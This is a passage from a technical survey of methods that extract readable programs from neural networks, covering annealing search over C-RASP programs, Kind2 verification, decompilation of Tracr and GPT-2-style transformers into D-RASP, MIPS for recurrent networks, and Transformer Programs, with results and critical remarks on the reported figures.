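Suppose the target is "more a's than b's" and the current program accepts if $\#b \le \#a$. It wrongly accepts every string with equal numbers of a's and b's. If the examples include ten such strings, they add 10,000 to the score. Changing ≤ to < removes all ten errors and leaves the program's size unchanged, so the search keeps the new program.

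If the search only ever accepted improvements, it could get stuck at a program that no single change improves. Simulated annealing avoids this by sometimes accepting a worse program. If the score rises by $\Delta$, the search accepts the change with probability

$$e^{-\Delta / T}$$

where $T$ is a "temperature" that falls over time. Jiang and colleagues start at $T = 1$, multiply it by 0.9995 after each step, and raise it by a fifth every 4,000 steps, for 100,000 steps in total.

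These numbers are strange together. Adding one node to the program raises the score by 100, and $e^{-100}$ is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. If the software uses the settings as published, it will practically never accept a worse program. It would then mostly move to programs with better scores, or between programs with equal scores.

The weights also allow a shorter program with some errors to score better than a longer correct one, because one error counts as much as ten nodes. For the language of balanced brackets, the search found a program that was wrong on two of 800 training strings. A correct program with more than 20 extra nodes would have had a worse score. This may be why the search returned the imperfect program, although it may also have just got stuck.

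### Checking candidates with Lustre and Kind2

When there is a trusted reference program, Jiang and colleagues can check a candidate against it exactly, using their translation into Lustre and the model checker Kind2.

A Lustre variable is an infinite stream of values, one for each time step, and the running totals that replace C-RASP's counts only refer to the previous step. With 0 standing for a and 1 for b in the input stream `I`, "more a's than b's" becomes:

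```
Na = if I = 0 then 1 else 0;
Nb = if I = 1 then 1 else 0;
Ca = (0 -> pre(Ca)) + Na;
Cb = (0 -> pre(Cb)) + Nb;
Out = Cb < Ca;
```

`pre(Ca)` is the value of `Ca` one step earlier, and `0 ->` supplies a zero at the first step, when there is no earlier value. On "aab", `Ca` is 1, 2, 2 and `Cb` is 0, 0, 1, so `Out` is true at the end.

C-RASP programs read finite strings, so the translation marks the end of the string with one symbol and fills the rest of the stream with another. To compare two programs, Kind2 takes both translations with a shared input and tries to prove that their outputs agree whenever a string ends. Induction allows a proof to cover strings of every length. For example, if two programs have equal totals at the first step, and each new symbol changes both totals by the same amount, the totals always stay equal.

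The paper uses the checker in two counterexample loops. One is minimisation, where the user supplies a correct program and wants a simpler equivalent. Kind2 compares each candidate with the original to find counterexamples.

In constrained learning, the user has labelled examples and a reference program that gives only part of the specification. The learnt program must fit the examples and accept nothing that the reference rejects. For instance, the reference might require an even number of symbols and specify nothing else. If Kind2 finds a string that the candidate accepts and the reference rejects, the learner adds the string to the examples as one to reject. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied such checks, called subset queries, alongside membership and equivalence queries.

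### Results on 22 languages

Jiang and colleagues tested the search on 18 languages that C-RASP can express, with a limit of 300 seconds. For each language, they had 1,000 examples of up to 100 symbols, half of them in the language. They used 800 for the search and kept 200 for evaluation.

Without the checker, the search found a program with no training errors for 13 of the 18 languages, and all 13 programs were also right on the other 200 strings. The 13 languages included strings of a's, then b's, then c's in equal numbers, which no finite automaton can recognise. Training accuracy was at least 99% on four of the other five languages and 93.1% on the fifth, strings with at least one "a". A single comparison is enough to recognise that language, so a random search can evidently miss very simple programs.

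Minimisation succeeded on 15 languages and constrained learning on 11. When minimisation succeeds, the result is provably equivalent to the original program on strings of every length. Constrained learning proves only that the program never accepts a string that the partial specification rejects. Both loops failed on brackets with a nesting limit of 3 or 12, and on one of the languages that require letters to appear in a certain order.

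C-RASP can't express the other four languages. The best training accuracy was 83.1% for parity and between 75.8% and 79.4% for the other three. (The main text gives 80% as the ceiling for all four, but the detailed results show that parity exceeded it.) The theory predicts these failures, and they come from the limits of C-RASP rather than from the search, since L* needs only a few queries to learn the two-state parity machine.

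### From labelled strings to a trained transformer

None of these C-RASP programs describes a trained transformer, because the labels came from the language definitions and Kind2 only compared programs with each other.

A transformer often learns something other than the language in its training data. Jiang and colleagues searched for programs that describe languages, and also trained transformers on many of the same languages. One language contains the strings made of a block of a's, then b's, then a's, then b's, where any block may be empty. The search took about nine seconds to find a program for it that made no errors on the 1,000 strings. After 17 minutes of training, the transformer was right on 66.4% of strings of up to 50 symbols and 49.9% of strings of 101 to 150. The program would therefore be a bad description of that transformer, even though it describes the language very well.

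The obvious fix is to have the transformer label the strings. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, do this with another kind of program, the register automaton, which is a finite automaton that reads numbers and can store a few of them for later comparison. For example, an automaton with one register can test whether a sequence always increases, by storing the last number and comparing it with the next.

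The transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) were used only to label sequences. A similar annealing search proposed an automaton, which then had to agree with the network on at least 570 of 600 new sequences. Passing this test is evidence that the two agree on at least 90% of sequences drawn in the same way, but it doesn't show that they are equivalent or how often they agree on other kinds of sequence.

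They also compared their search with RALib, which learns register automata from queries, much as L* learns finite ones. They answered its queries using the true rule, not a network. RALib learnt 15 of 18 languages exactly, each within 30 seconds, but timed out or crashed on the three that required two registers. The annealing search reached at least 99.4% accuracy on 17 of the 18, including those three, but got stuck at 79% on the language that requires even numbers of both a's and b's. Queries seem to work better when the rule fits the learner's assumptions, while random search seems to fail less badly when it doesn't.

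Hong and colleagues also measured how well facts about an automaton carry over to the network it is meant to describe. They used an exact checker to search for small changes to a sequence that would flip the automaton's answer, then ran each changed sequence through the network. In 142 of 190 runs, they found a change that flipped the network's answer too, but along the way they discarded 1,837 changes that flipped only the automaton's.

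The same would apply to C-RASP programs learnt from a transformer's labels. If Kind2 proved that such a program never accepts an unbalanced string, the proof would hold for strings of every length, but it would not cover the transformer. If Kind2 found an unbalanced string that the program accepts, running the transformer on that string would show whether the transformer makes the same mistake.

Kind2 could also search for strings on which two candidate programs differ, and the transformer could then label them. This would probably rule out wrong programs faster than using random strings. However, if the transformer's errors follow no short rule, every small program would eventually disagree with it on some string, and the search would have to allow either some disagreement or a much longer program.

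## Decompiling the weights of an ordinary transformer

Decompilation tries to translate a transformer's weights into a program instead of learning from the transformer's answers. An easier version of this problem starts from weights that came from a program.

### Recovering code from compiled weights

Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformers, so it can produce any number of networks paired with the programs they run. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) trained a decompiler on these pairs.

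They built random programs from a pool of variables that at first held only `tokens` and `indices`. At each step, they picked an operation at random, filled its inputs from the pool and added the result to the pool. Later, they removed variables once an operation had used them, until only one was left as the output. After throwing out programs that Tracr couldn't compile properly or quickly, they had about 533,000, each with 5 to 12 lines.

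The decompiler is a transformer adapted from a speech-to-text model. It takes the weights as input, one matrix per token, and writes the program piece by piece. Thurnherr and Riesen tested it on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one test, they supplied the correct code up to each point and had the decompiler predict only the next piece. In the other, it had to continue from its own earlier output.

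| Decompiled program | Correct code supplied | Continuing from its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Behaves like the original | 41% | 73% |

The paper reports exact recovery for over 30% of programs and equivalent behaviour for over 70%, but these figures come from different tests. The right-hand column shows the realistic test, since someone decompiling an unknown network doesn't have the correct code to supply. Many of the programs that weren't identical differed harmlessly. In one case, the decompiler confused "the absolute value of x" with "x if it is positive, otherwise 0", but both gave the same result because the program applied the function to a count, which is never negative.

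Most entries in compiled weight matrices are zero, and the rest form clear shapes such as lines and triangles, according to *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, a blog post about the same project. Trained matrices, by contrast, are dense and look almost random. Besides lacking superposition, compiled models have only hard attention and often more layers than they need, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). Current language models also break several of Tracr's assumptions, including absolute positions and the absence of normalisation (*A CPU Inside an LLM*, 2026).

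Size is another obstacle, because the decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it can handle. But the lack of training data is probably more fundamental. Training a decompiler for ordinary networks in this way would require a huge number of trained networks with known programs, and hardly any exist.

### A language for ordinary weights

Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by using algebra, rather than a trained decompiler, to rewrite a trained network as a very long program, which they then shorten. The programs are in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a dialect in which `select` gives each pair of positions a score instead of marking it true or false.

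A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position, both are one-hot vectors, which are all zeros except for a single 1. If the alphabet is a, b, n, then "n" is (0, 0, 1). A selector takes a query variable $v_q$, a key variable $v_k$ and a matrix $A$, and computes

$$\alpha(i,j) = v_q(i)^\top A\, v_k(j)$$

When both variables are one-hot, this picks out one entry of $A$, so the matrix is a lookup table. If both are `token`, the entry in row "n" and column "a" is the score an "n" gives to an earlier "a".

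`aggregate` adds up one or more selectors, turns the totals into weights with a softmax, and averages a variable $w$:

$$v(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, w(j), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_r \alpha_r(i,j)\right)}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp\left(\sum_r \alpha_r(i,k)\right)}$$

With no selectors, every score is zero and the result is a plain average, as in C-RASP. If matching pairs score 10,000 and all others score 0, practically all the weight goes to the matches, as in the original RASP. The softmax also allows weightings between these two extremes, and a trained head may well use them.

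The other operations are simpler. `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP does. `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens, and the program adds these scores together to make its prediction.

### One head as four selectors

In the first layer, the vector at position $i$ is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. If $t_i$ and $p_i$ are the one-hot vectors for the token and the position, then $x_i = E t_i + P p_i$. Substituting this into a head's attention score $(Qx_i)^\top(Kx_j)$ and multiplying out gives four terms:

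$$s_{ij} = t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_j + t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_j + p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_j + p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_j$$

Each term is a selector, with the product in brackets as its matrix:

| Query | Key | Something it could express |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Token | Each letter reads from earlier copies of itself |
| Token | Position | An end marker reads from the first position |
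| Position | Token | The tenth position reads from opening brackets |
| Position | Position | Each position reads from the one before it |

The head's output splits in the same way, into a weighted average of `token` and a weighted average of `pos`.

The rows and columns of these matrices stand for tokens and positions, and the dimensions of the residual stream no longer appear. This removes much of the arbitrariness that makes raw weights hard to read. Rotating the stream changes $E$, $Q$ and $K$ individually, but the changes cancel in the product $E^\top Q^\top K E$. The number of lines in the program also doesn't depend on the width of the stream, whereas older translations of transformers into logic usually need a formula for every dimension, most of which have no clear meaning.

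### Making layer normalisation linear

Multiplying out only works if every step before the attention score is linear, and layer normalisation isn't. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. That deviation depends on the token and the position together, so their contributions no longer separate. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can stand in for the division:

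$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \quad\longrightarrow\quad (x-\bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned parameters, $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma'$ is the new constant. Any GPT-2-type transformer that satisfies this linear layer-norm assumption has a D-RASP program with the same outputs.

The assumption is less drastic than it looks. Baroni and colleagues found in 2025 that they could fine-tune language models to satisfy it with little loss of performance. But Huang and colleagues want to describe the model they were given, so they don't fine-tune it first. They fit only the constants and then check whether the outputs have changed much, a check that some models fail.

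### Why the exact program is so long

The second layer can use everything the first layer produced. Suppose $n$ variables enter a layer with $H$ heads. Any variable can be the query and any can be the key, so each head needs $n^2$ selectors. Each head also makes an averaged copy of every variable, which brings the total to $n(1+H)$, and the MLP doubles this if it has a separate operation for each variable. With four heads, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer:

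| Layer | Variables coming in | Selectors | Variables going out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 20,000 |

This is why the four-layer most-frequent-character model needs 16,201,616 lines, nearly all of them selectors in the last layer. The one-layer model needs only 56. By the same formula, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would need more than $10^{32}$ lines.

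### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the full program for a deep model by pruning in stages. They first prune whole connections, which leaves a much smaller graph. They then expand only that graph into paths, prune those, expand the remaining paths into individual selectors, and prune again.

Pruning can also simplify a line without deleting it. If a selector depends only on the key, a single list of scores replaces its matrix. Where possible, several small MLPs with one input each replace an MLP with many inputs. This worked for 88% of the MLP operations in the published programs.

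For a model with one layer and one head, the exact program has 13 lines. These are the ones that survive when the task is to find the most frequent character:

```
 1. s1 = select(q=token, k=token)               cut
 2. s2 = select(q=token, k=pos)                 cut
 3. s3 = select(q=pos, k=token)                 cut
 4. s4 = select(q=pos, k=pos)                   cut
 5. a1 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=token)      kept, without selectors
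 6. a2 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=pos)        cut
 7. m = element_wise_op(token, pos, a1, a2)     cut
 8. logits1 = project(token)                    cut
 9. logits2 = project(pos)                      cut
10. logits3 = project(a1)                       kept
11. logits4 = project(a2)                       cut
12. logits5 = project(m)                        cut
13. prediction = softmax(sum of the logits)     kept
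```

The procedure tries to replace each learned matrix and function in the remaining lines with a primitive from a hand-written library. For matrices, the primitives include "the same token", "the position just before", "every third position" and "always the start marker". For MLPs, they include leaving the input unchanged and keeping only its largest entry. The procedure accepts a matrix from the library if the program keeps at least 95% of the match accuracy it had after pruning. If no matrix in the library meets this threshold, the procedure pushes the entries of the learned matrix towards zeros and whole numbers, which makes it easier to interpret.

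Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program and the original model make the same prediction at every scored position. It is strict for long outputs, because a single difference makes the whole input a mismatch. If the two agreed at each position independently with probability 99.9%, they would match on about 90% of inputs with 100 scored positions. It is lenient in another way, because it is based on only the top choice or, for formal languages, the set of symbols that may come next, rather than the probabilities.

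Huang and colleagues vary the penalty on length to get a range of programs, and take the shortest one that reaches their threshold of 90% match accuracy. The threshold applies to the pruned program, before the library step, so the final version can fall below it. Two of the published programs did, ending at 80% and 86%. On average, though, accuracy stayed at 95% after the library step.

### Which models they could decompile

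Huang and colleagues trained small models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The models had one, two or four layers, with at most four heads in each. For every task, they kept the model that did best on long inputs, along with some others for comparison. For the best models, the results were:

| | Generalised to longer inputs | Didn't generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |
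| Formal languages | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |

The three algorithmic tasks on which no model generalised were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. The model for one of the three formal languages in the right-hand column narrowly missed the 90% cut-off, with 88.3% of the longest strings right.

The programs don't depend much on the pruning settings. For each of 21 models, Huang and colleagues compared all the pruning runs that reached 90%. For 17 of the models, every run gave the published graph, a part of it, or a larger graph that contained it. For 10, every run gave the published program.

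### The most frequent character

With no selectors left, line 5 takes a plain average, which again gives "a" a share of 3/8 on "banana". Line 10 multiplies the shares by a matrix from the library that has 10,000 on the diagonal for ordinary letters and zeros for markers. The scores are therefore 3,750 for "a", 2,500 for "n" and 1,250 for "b", from which line 13 predicts "a". The zeros matter for very short strings such as "b", where the letter and the two markers each have a share of 1/3 and would otherwise tie.

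This program matches the one-layer model on 99% of inputs, but this match accuracy doesn't measure whether the two assign similar probabilities. The program's two highest scores differ by 1,250, so it gives "a" a probability of almost 1, while the model may have given "a" a lower probability.

### Brackets up to four deep

Another program describes a model trained on balanced brackets that nest at most four deep. After each symbol, the model has to say which symbols may come next. The program has four lines:

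```
1. a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)                   # share of each symbol so far
2. new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)                    # a learned function
3. logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))    # pass the scores on unchanged
4. prediction = sigmoid(logits1)                   # a positive score means "allowed"
```

Line 1 computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. Line 2 turns these into scores. Some of the scores that Huang and colleagues recorded are:

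| String so far | Share of [ | Share of ] | Share of start marker | Score for [ | Score for ] | Score for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 270.4 | −95.6 | 246.6 |
| [ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 52.3 | 17.9 | −20.8 |
| [] | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 83.4 | −32.7 | 79.6 |
| [[[[ | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | −9.6 | 6.2 | −9.1 |

All the signs are right. After "[[[[", for example, only a closing bracket is allowed.

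The start marker is what makes this possible. Without it, "[" and "[[[[" would look the same, because both consist entirely of opening brackets. Since the marker occurs exactly once, its share works as a unit of measurement. After "[[[[", the share of opening brackets is four times that of the marker, so four brackets are open. Huang and colleagues summarise the learned function in three rules:

- An opening bracket is allowed if fewer than four brackets are open.
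- A closing bracket is allowed if at least one is open.
- The string may end if none is open.

These rules are the researchers' interpretation of line 2, based on a sample of inputs. Nothing in the library matched the function, so the program still contains a learned MLP. A large matrix or a whole MLP takes up only one line, so counting lines makes some programs look simpler than they are.

The program also gives "[]" and "][" the same scores because they contain the same symbols, so it would wrongly allow "][" to end. The C-RASP bracket program avoids this mistake by counting violations. Huang and colleagues trained and tested their formal-language models only on valid strings, so this kind of error couldn't lower the match accuracy. In the extreme case, the language of strings that contain only ones, the program is a single line that makes the same prediction for every input, much like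 the one-state machine that Adriaensen and Maene extracted.

### Sorting, and a change during training

The sorting program repeatedly looks for the next larger number. Given 10, 15, 4, 9, it begins with the smallest number, 4. It then gives the most weight to numbers slightly larger than the current one. At 4 it reads mostly from 9, and a learned function turns this blend into a clear choice. At 15 there is no larger number, so the weight spreads over many numbers, and the same function responds by ending the output. Both the matrix and the function are readable, although neither came from the library.

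Decompiling a model at different points in training can reveal changes in its method that measuring accuracy would miss. One task was to copy strings in which symbols may repeat but no pair of neighbours does, such as "cacti". The correct symbol after a "c" depends on the symbol before that "c". At training step 3,300, the decompiled program used two selectors, one matching the current symbol and the other matching the previous one. Their scores were added, so the position where both matched scored highest. In the final model, an MLP instead combined three neighbouring symbols into one variable. Both versions copied over 99% of the longest strings correctly.

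### What a failed decompilation means

Huang and colleagues treat the failures as findings about the models. They think a model that doesn't generalise probably relies on a tangle of heuristics, so there is no short program to find. It is also possible that the model follows a short procedure that the method missed.

Their explanation has some independent support. Theory already predicted that no C-RASP program exists for parity. They also took six models that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on long ones, and looked for programs that only had to match the models up to that length. This worked for three of them. For the other three, making layer normalisation linear still reduced the match to almost nothing, even though the models were at least 99.4% right on those inputs. So even on inputs they get right, these models do something complicated, or at least rely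 on normalisation in a way that D-RASP can't express.

That second possibility is hard to dismiss, because linear normalisation was the step at which the failures occurred. The five languages whose models generalised but resisted decompilation are the best evidence on this point:

- strings without three zeros in a row
- brackets up to three deep
- repetitions of "aaaa"
- repetitions of "abab"
- a version of the flip-flop language

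C-RASP can't express the flip-flop language, so that failure fits the theory, though the model's good test score may only mean that the test strings weren't hard enough. The other four languages all have short programs. The clearest case is brackets up to three deep, because the method succeeded for depths 2, 4 and 12, and changing "four" to "three" in the rules above gives a correct program for depth 3. The depth 3 model was right on all the test strings but may have learned a stranger solution. Either way, the existence of a short program for a language doesn't guarantee that the method will find one in the model.

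These models were not too big either. Three of the five have one layer with one head, so their exact programs would have about 13 lines if normalisation were linear. Layer normalisation divides each position's vector by a single number. A language with an operation for that division could probably describe these models exactly in a few more lines, though people might not be able to read the result.

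The link between generalisation and decompilation also looks weaker when models are retrained with different random seeds. Huang and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that had to find the majority bit in each of three interleaved strings. None generalised, but two could be decompiled. When the task was copying strings with no repeated pairs, all ten copies generalised, but only seven could be decompiled.

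A success is much more informative than a failure because it produces a specific program to inspect and test. If the method fails, the model may have no short program, or it may have one that cannot work without normalisation.

A different kind of experiment could help to separate these cases. *Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP* starts with a program for the task and looks for its intermediate results inside the network. For several algorithms, a linear readout could recover these results from the activations, and interventions showed that the model needed them for high accuracy. The same approach could be used to look for the number of open brackets in the depth-3 bracket model. It requires a guess at the program, but it doesn't require the normalisation to be linear.

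### Limits of the method

All the evidence comes from small GPT-2-style models, each trained on a single task. These models encode absolute positions by adding a separate vector for each position to the token's embedding, and the four selectors depend on this. Many newer models use rotary encodings, which change the attention score according to the distance between two tokens. Such models would have no position vector to split off, and a first-layer head would need something like a separate token-by-token matrix for every distance.

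Greater depth alone could make the decompiled program harder to interpret, even if the transformer's design is otherwise unchanged. If no library function fits an MLP, and later heads and MLPs build on its output, some variables may have to stay in the residual stream's own coordinates, where individual numbers have no clear meaning. Huang and colleagues didn't encounter this in their small models but acknowledge that it can happen.

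Huang and colleagues leave language models to future work, and the size of the matrices would be a problem there. In the bracket model, a token-by-token matrix has only a few rows, so a person can check every entry. In a language model, a single selector could have billions of entries, so even a three-line program could be unreadable.

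## Networks simplified or designed so that code can be read off

Layer normalisation, overlapping features and huge numbers of paths make ordinary transformers hard to decompile. Someone who is training a network anyway can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing one that is easier to translate into code. They can train ordinary networks of many sizes and keep the smallest that works or, more strictly, restrict the design so that whatever the network learns corresponds to code.

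### The smallest network that does the job

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, took the first approach with a method called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). It works on recurrent networks, which update a state vector $h$ with each input $x$ and compute an output $y$ from the state:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

Both $f$ and $g$ are MLPs. If MIPS can find formulas for them, it has a complete program, because the rest is just a loop over the input.

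MIPS first looks for the smallest network that solves the task. Five numbers determine the size: the length of the state vector, and the width and depth of each MLP. There are about 75 million combinations, so MIPS ranks them from simple to complex and tries only some of them. It moves up the ranking, training five networks at each size, until one gets every example in a test batch right. Then it searches back down for a simpler one. The resulting size is often informative. For example, a network that outputs the number from $k$ steps ago has to store $k+1$ numbers, and the smallest network MIPS found for this task had a state vector of that length.

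Small networks can still have messy weights, partly because many choices of weights give the same outputs. If $f$ is linear, MIPS chooses weights that make the components of the state interact as little as possible. It also removes unnecessary constants and rounds any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.

One network adds up the last five numbers. Without the clean-up, its program has lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With it, the main part of the program is:

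```
next_a = x
next_b = a
next_c = b
next_d = c
next_e = d
y = a+b+c+d+e
```

The new values replace the old ones before the last line runs. Each input moves along a row of five variables, and the output is their sum.

### Turning states into integers and bits

The states of a trained network are still decimals, but when the inputs are bits or whole numbers, the states often fall close to a regular grid. MIPS's integer autoencoder works out which whole number each state stands for.

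Suppose the state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbouring values are 1.5, 3 and 1.5, which are all multiples of 1.5. The states therefore fit the formula

$$h = 1.5k + 0.2$$

with $k$ equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. (The missing value, $k=3$, would be a state of 4.7, which never occurred in the data.) MIPS finds the 1.5 with Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. Trained values are never exact, so it treats a small enough remainder as zero. For longer state vectors, it applies the same idea to areas and volumes.

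The numbering is partly arbitrary. The formula $1.5k + 1.7$ fits equally well with $k$ equal to 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the numbers could also run backwards. This arbitrariness probably explains some of the odder programs. The program for a running total, for example, starts at 884, subtracts each input, and outputs 884 minus the result, which is correct but roundabout.

MIPS looks for clusters instead when the state holds bits. Two bits have four combinations, so the states should form four clusters. MIPS tries every way of labelling the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 labellings for two bits and 40,320 for three, but about $2 \times 10^{13}$ for four, so this works only when the state holds very few bits.

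Once the states are integers or bits, $f$ and $g$ are lookup tables, and the last step is to search for a short formula that fits each table, which is called symbolic regression. If the function is linear, MIPS fits the coefficients and rounds them. For more complicated functions of integers, it tries formulas of up to six symbols, using operations such as addition, remainder and absolute value.

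The program for adding two binary numbers has two variables, the output `a` and the carry `b`. If `c` and `d` are the next digits of the two numbers, the program computes:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

The symbol `^` gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so the first line gives 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1. This is how the program adds 3 (binary 011) and 1 (binary 001), starting from the lowest digit:

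| Step | Carry in | Digit of 3 | Digit of 1 | Output | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The output, read from the highest digit down, is 100, which is binary for 4. The program does ordinary column addition. Michaud and colleagues translated it by hand into Dafny, a language with a built-in prover, and proved that the program adds every pair of ten-digit binary numbers correctly. Testing every pair would also have worked, since there are only about a million.

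### What MIPS solved

Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 tasks and counted a task as solved only if the program was always right. MIPS solved 32. The journal version of the paper, *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), lists the kind of formula that each task called for:

| Kind of formula | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 17 |
| Boolean (bits only) | 15 | 10 |
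| Other formulas | 27 | 5 |
| MIPS not expected to work | 2 | 0 |

MIPS is therefore very good at sums and delays, and much weaker at anything that needs a search for a nonlinear formula. The benchmark left out every task that the recurrent networks couldn't learn, so the 30 failures are all failures to extract a program. In some cases, a few wrong entries in the lookup table prevented an exact formula from fitting. In others, such as finding the most frequent digit, the network stored continuous quantities, so there were no whole numbers to recover.

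GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the same tasks but missed 13 of the 32 that MIPS solved. The comparison used a model from January 2024, and language models have since become much better at writing code. It was also uneven, because GPT-4 Turbo saw a pair of ten-number lists and had three attempts, while each of the recurrent networks trained on at least 40 million examples. Michaud and colleagues aimed to show that a program can be extracted from a trained network with no person inspecting the network and no human-written code to learn from, rather than to beat language models.

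### Transformers built from named variables

MIPS relies on training to produce tidy states, but training doesn't always do so. Friedman and colleagues required tidiness in their Transformer Programs, which are transformers restricted so that each trained model converts directly into Python.

In a Transformer Program, each component writes its output to its own part of the residual stream, so the output behaves like a named variable. The model starts with two variables, the token and the position, and each head or MLP adds one more. Most variables can take only a few values, such as eight.

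An attention head of the main type learns which variables to use as its query, key and value, and which one key value to match with each query value. At each position, it reads from the nearest position that matches, or from the first token if none matches. Other heads count the matches. An MLP reads two variables and works as a lookup table, so listing its output for every pair of values describes it completely.

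Training normally works by making many tiny changes, but a choice between two variables can't change by a tiny amount. During training, each choice is therefore a set of probabilities, and the model uses a random blend of the options. A setting called the temperature controls the blend. At a high temperature several options contribute, and at a low one nearly all the weight goes to a single option. Friedman and colleagues gradually lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01, and at the end they kept only the most probable option for each choice. (This gradual lowering is called annealing.)

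The Python program performs the same steps as the finished network, so by construction it matches the network's behaviour and is faithful to its mechanism. One small model learned to read strings such as "a1b2b2a" and output the number that had followed the last letter earlier in the string, which is 1 here. It has two layers with one head each, and it was right on every test string. Its code works as an induction head, but lists the first layer's behaviour case by case, as in "from position 5, read position 4", instead of giving the general rule, "read from the position before".

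### Readable lines, long programs

Such lists of cases make the programs long. These are the results for the best models on seven tasks, with inputs of up to 16 symbols for brackets and eight for everything else:

| Task | Accuracy | Lines of Python |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.8% | 713 |
| Count how often each character occurs | 100% | 160 |
| Count the characters that share each frequency | 98.4% | 423 |
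| Sort | 99.8% | 635 |
| List characters in order of frequency | 75.7% | 666 |
| Check one kind of bracket | 99.3% | 892 |
| Check two kinds of bracket | 99.1% | 733 |

These lengths include some library functions and were measured after an automatic clean-up. A person can reverse a string with a few lines of RASP, so 713 lines is a lot. Notation explains only part of the length. Friedman and colleagues examined a smaller sorting program, of about 300 lines, and found that it used a variety of heuristics. For example, one head attends to a 1 when the model is filling positions 1 and 2, and to a 4 when it is filling positions 3 to 6. Each rule is easy to follow, but it's hard to tell from hundreds of them whether the program sorts correctly. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the programs can be complicated and unintuitive, and suggest reading the larger ones as collections of separate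 features, not as single algorithms.

Standard transformers were more accurate on most of the tasks. When the maximum length and the number of different symbols both rose from 8 to 16, the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the worst case.

The programs might be too restricted to express good solutions, or training might fail to find them. To find out, Friedman and colleagues took the larger version of string reversal and set parts of the model by hand to match a known two-layer solution, leaving the rest to training:

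| Left to training | Accuracy in three runs |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.2%, 23.6%, 24.1% |
| Only the MLP's table and the output weights | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| The same, plus the MLP's choice of inputs | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
| The same as the second row, plus the second head's choice of variables | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |

A good program for this task clearly exists, and training misses it mostly because it can't find the right attention choices. Giving the model more useful building blocks sometimes helps. Menon and Beloglazov's *Modular Counts, Smarter Programs* supplied a running count of each symbol as an extra input. Accuracy rose from 50.9% to 98.1% on the harder version of counting characters that share a frequency, but only from 54.1% to 57.1% on listing characters by frequency. The smaller gain may be noise, because the paper used a single random seed. Choosing this input also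 requires a person to guess correctly that the task is about counting.

Transformer Programs can handle some real text. When labelling the names of people, places and organisations in news articles, a Transformer Program had an F1 score (which penalises both missed names and false alarms) of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for giving each word its most common label. Both transformers were small and started from pretrained word vectors. In the program's code, for instance, a preceding "at" or "In" makes the label "location" more likely. When judging whether film reviews were positive, the program was right 77.9% of the time, but a method that ignores word order was right 77.8% of the time, so the attention heads can't have contributed much.

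### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, made three changes to this design:

- Training gradually switches from softmax to sparsemax, which can give an unlikely option a probability of exactly zero.
- Attention heads can combine yes-or-no matching with graded scores, and a small network sets the balance between them.
- The heads that count can also take positions into account.

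On listing characters by frequency, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.8%, and the program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894. Switching to sparsemax alone would have shortened the program to 920 lines but lowered accuracy to 73.6%, so the graded scores seem to make up for the lost accuracy. On classifying questions by topic, the program shrank from 5,520 lines to 827 with almost no loss of accuracy.

The largest gain in accuracy that Lai-Dang and colleagues report depends on a low baseline. On the task of counting characters that share a frequency, they report 91.8%, up from 66.8% for the original design. But the 66.8% comes from their own rerun, and Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.4% for the same task. The program lengths in the two papers aren't comparable either, since Lai-Dang and colleagues count active rules instead of printed lines.

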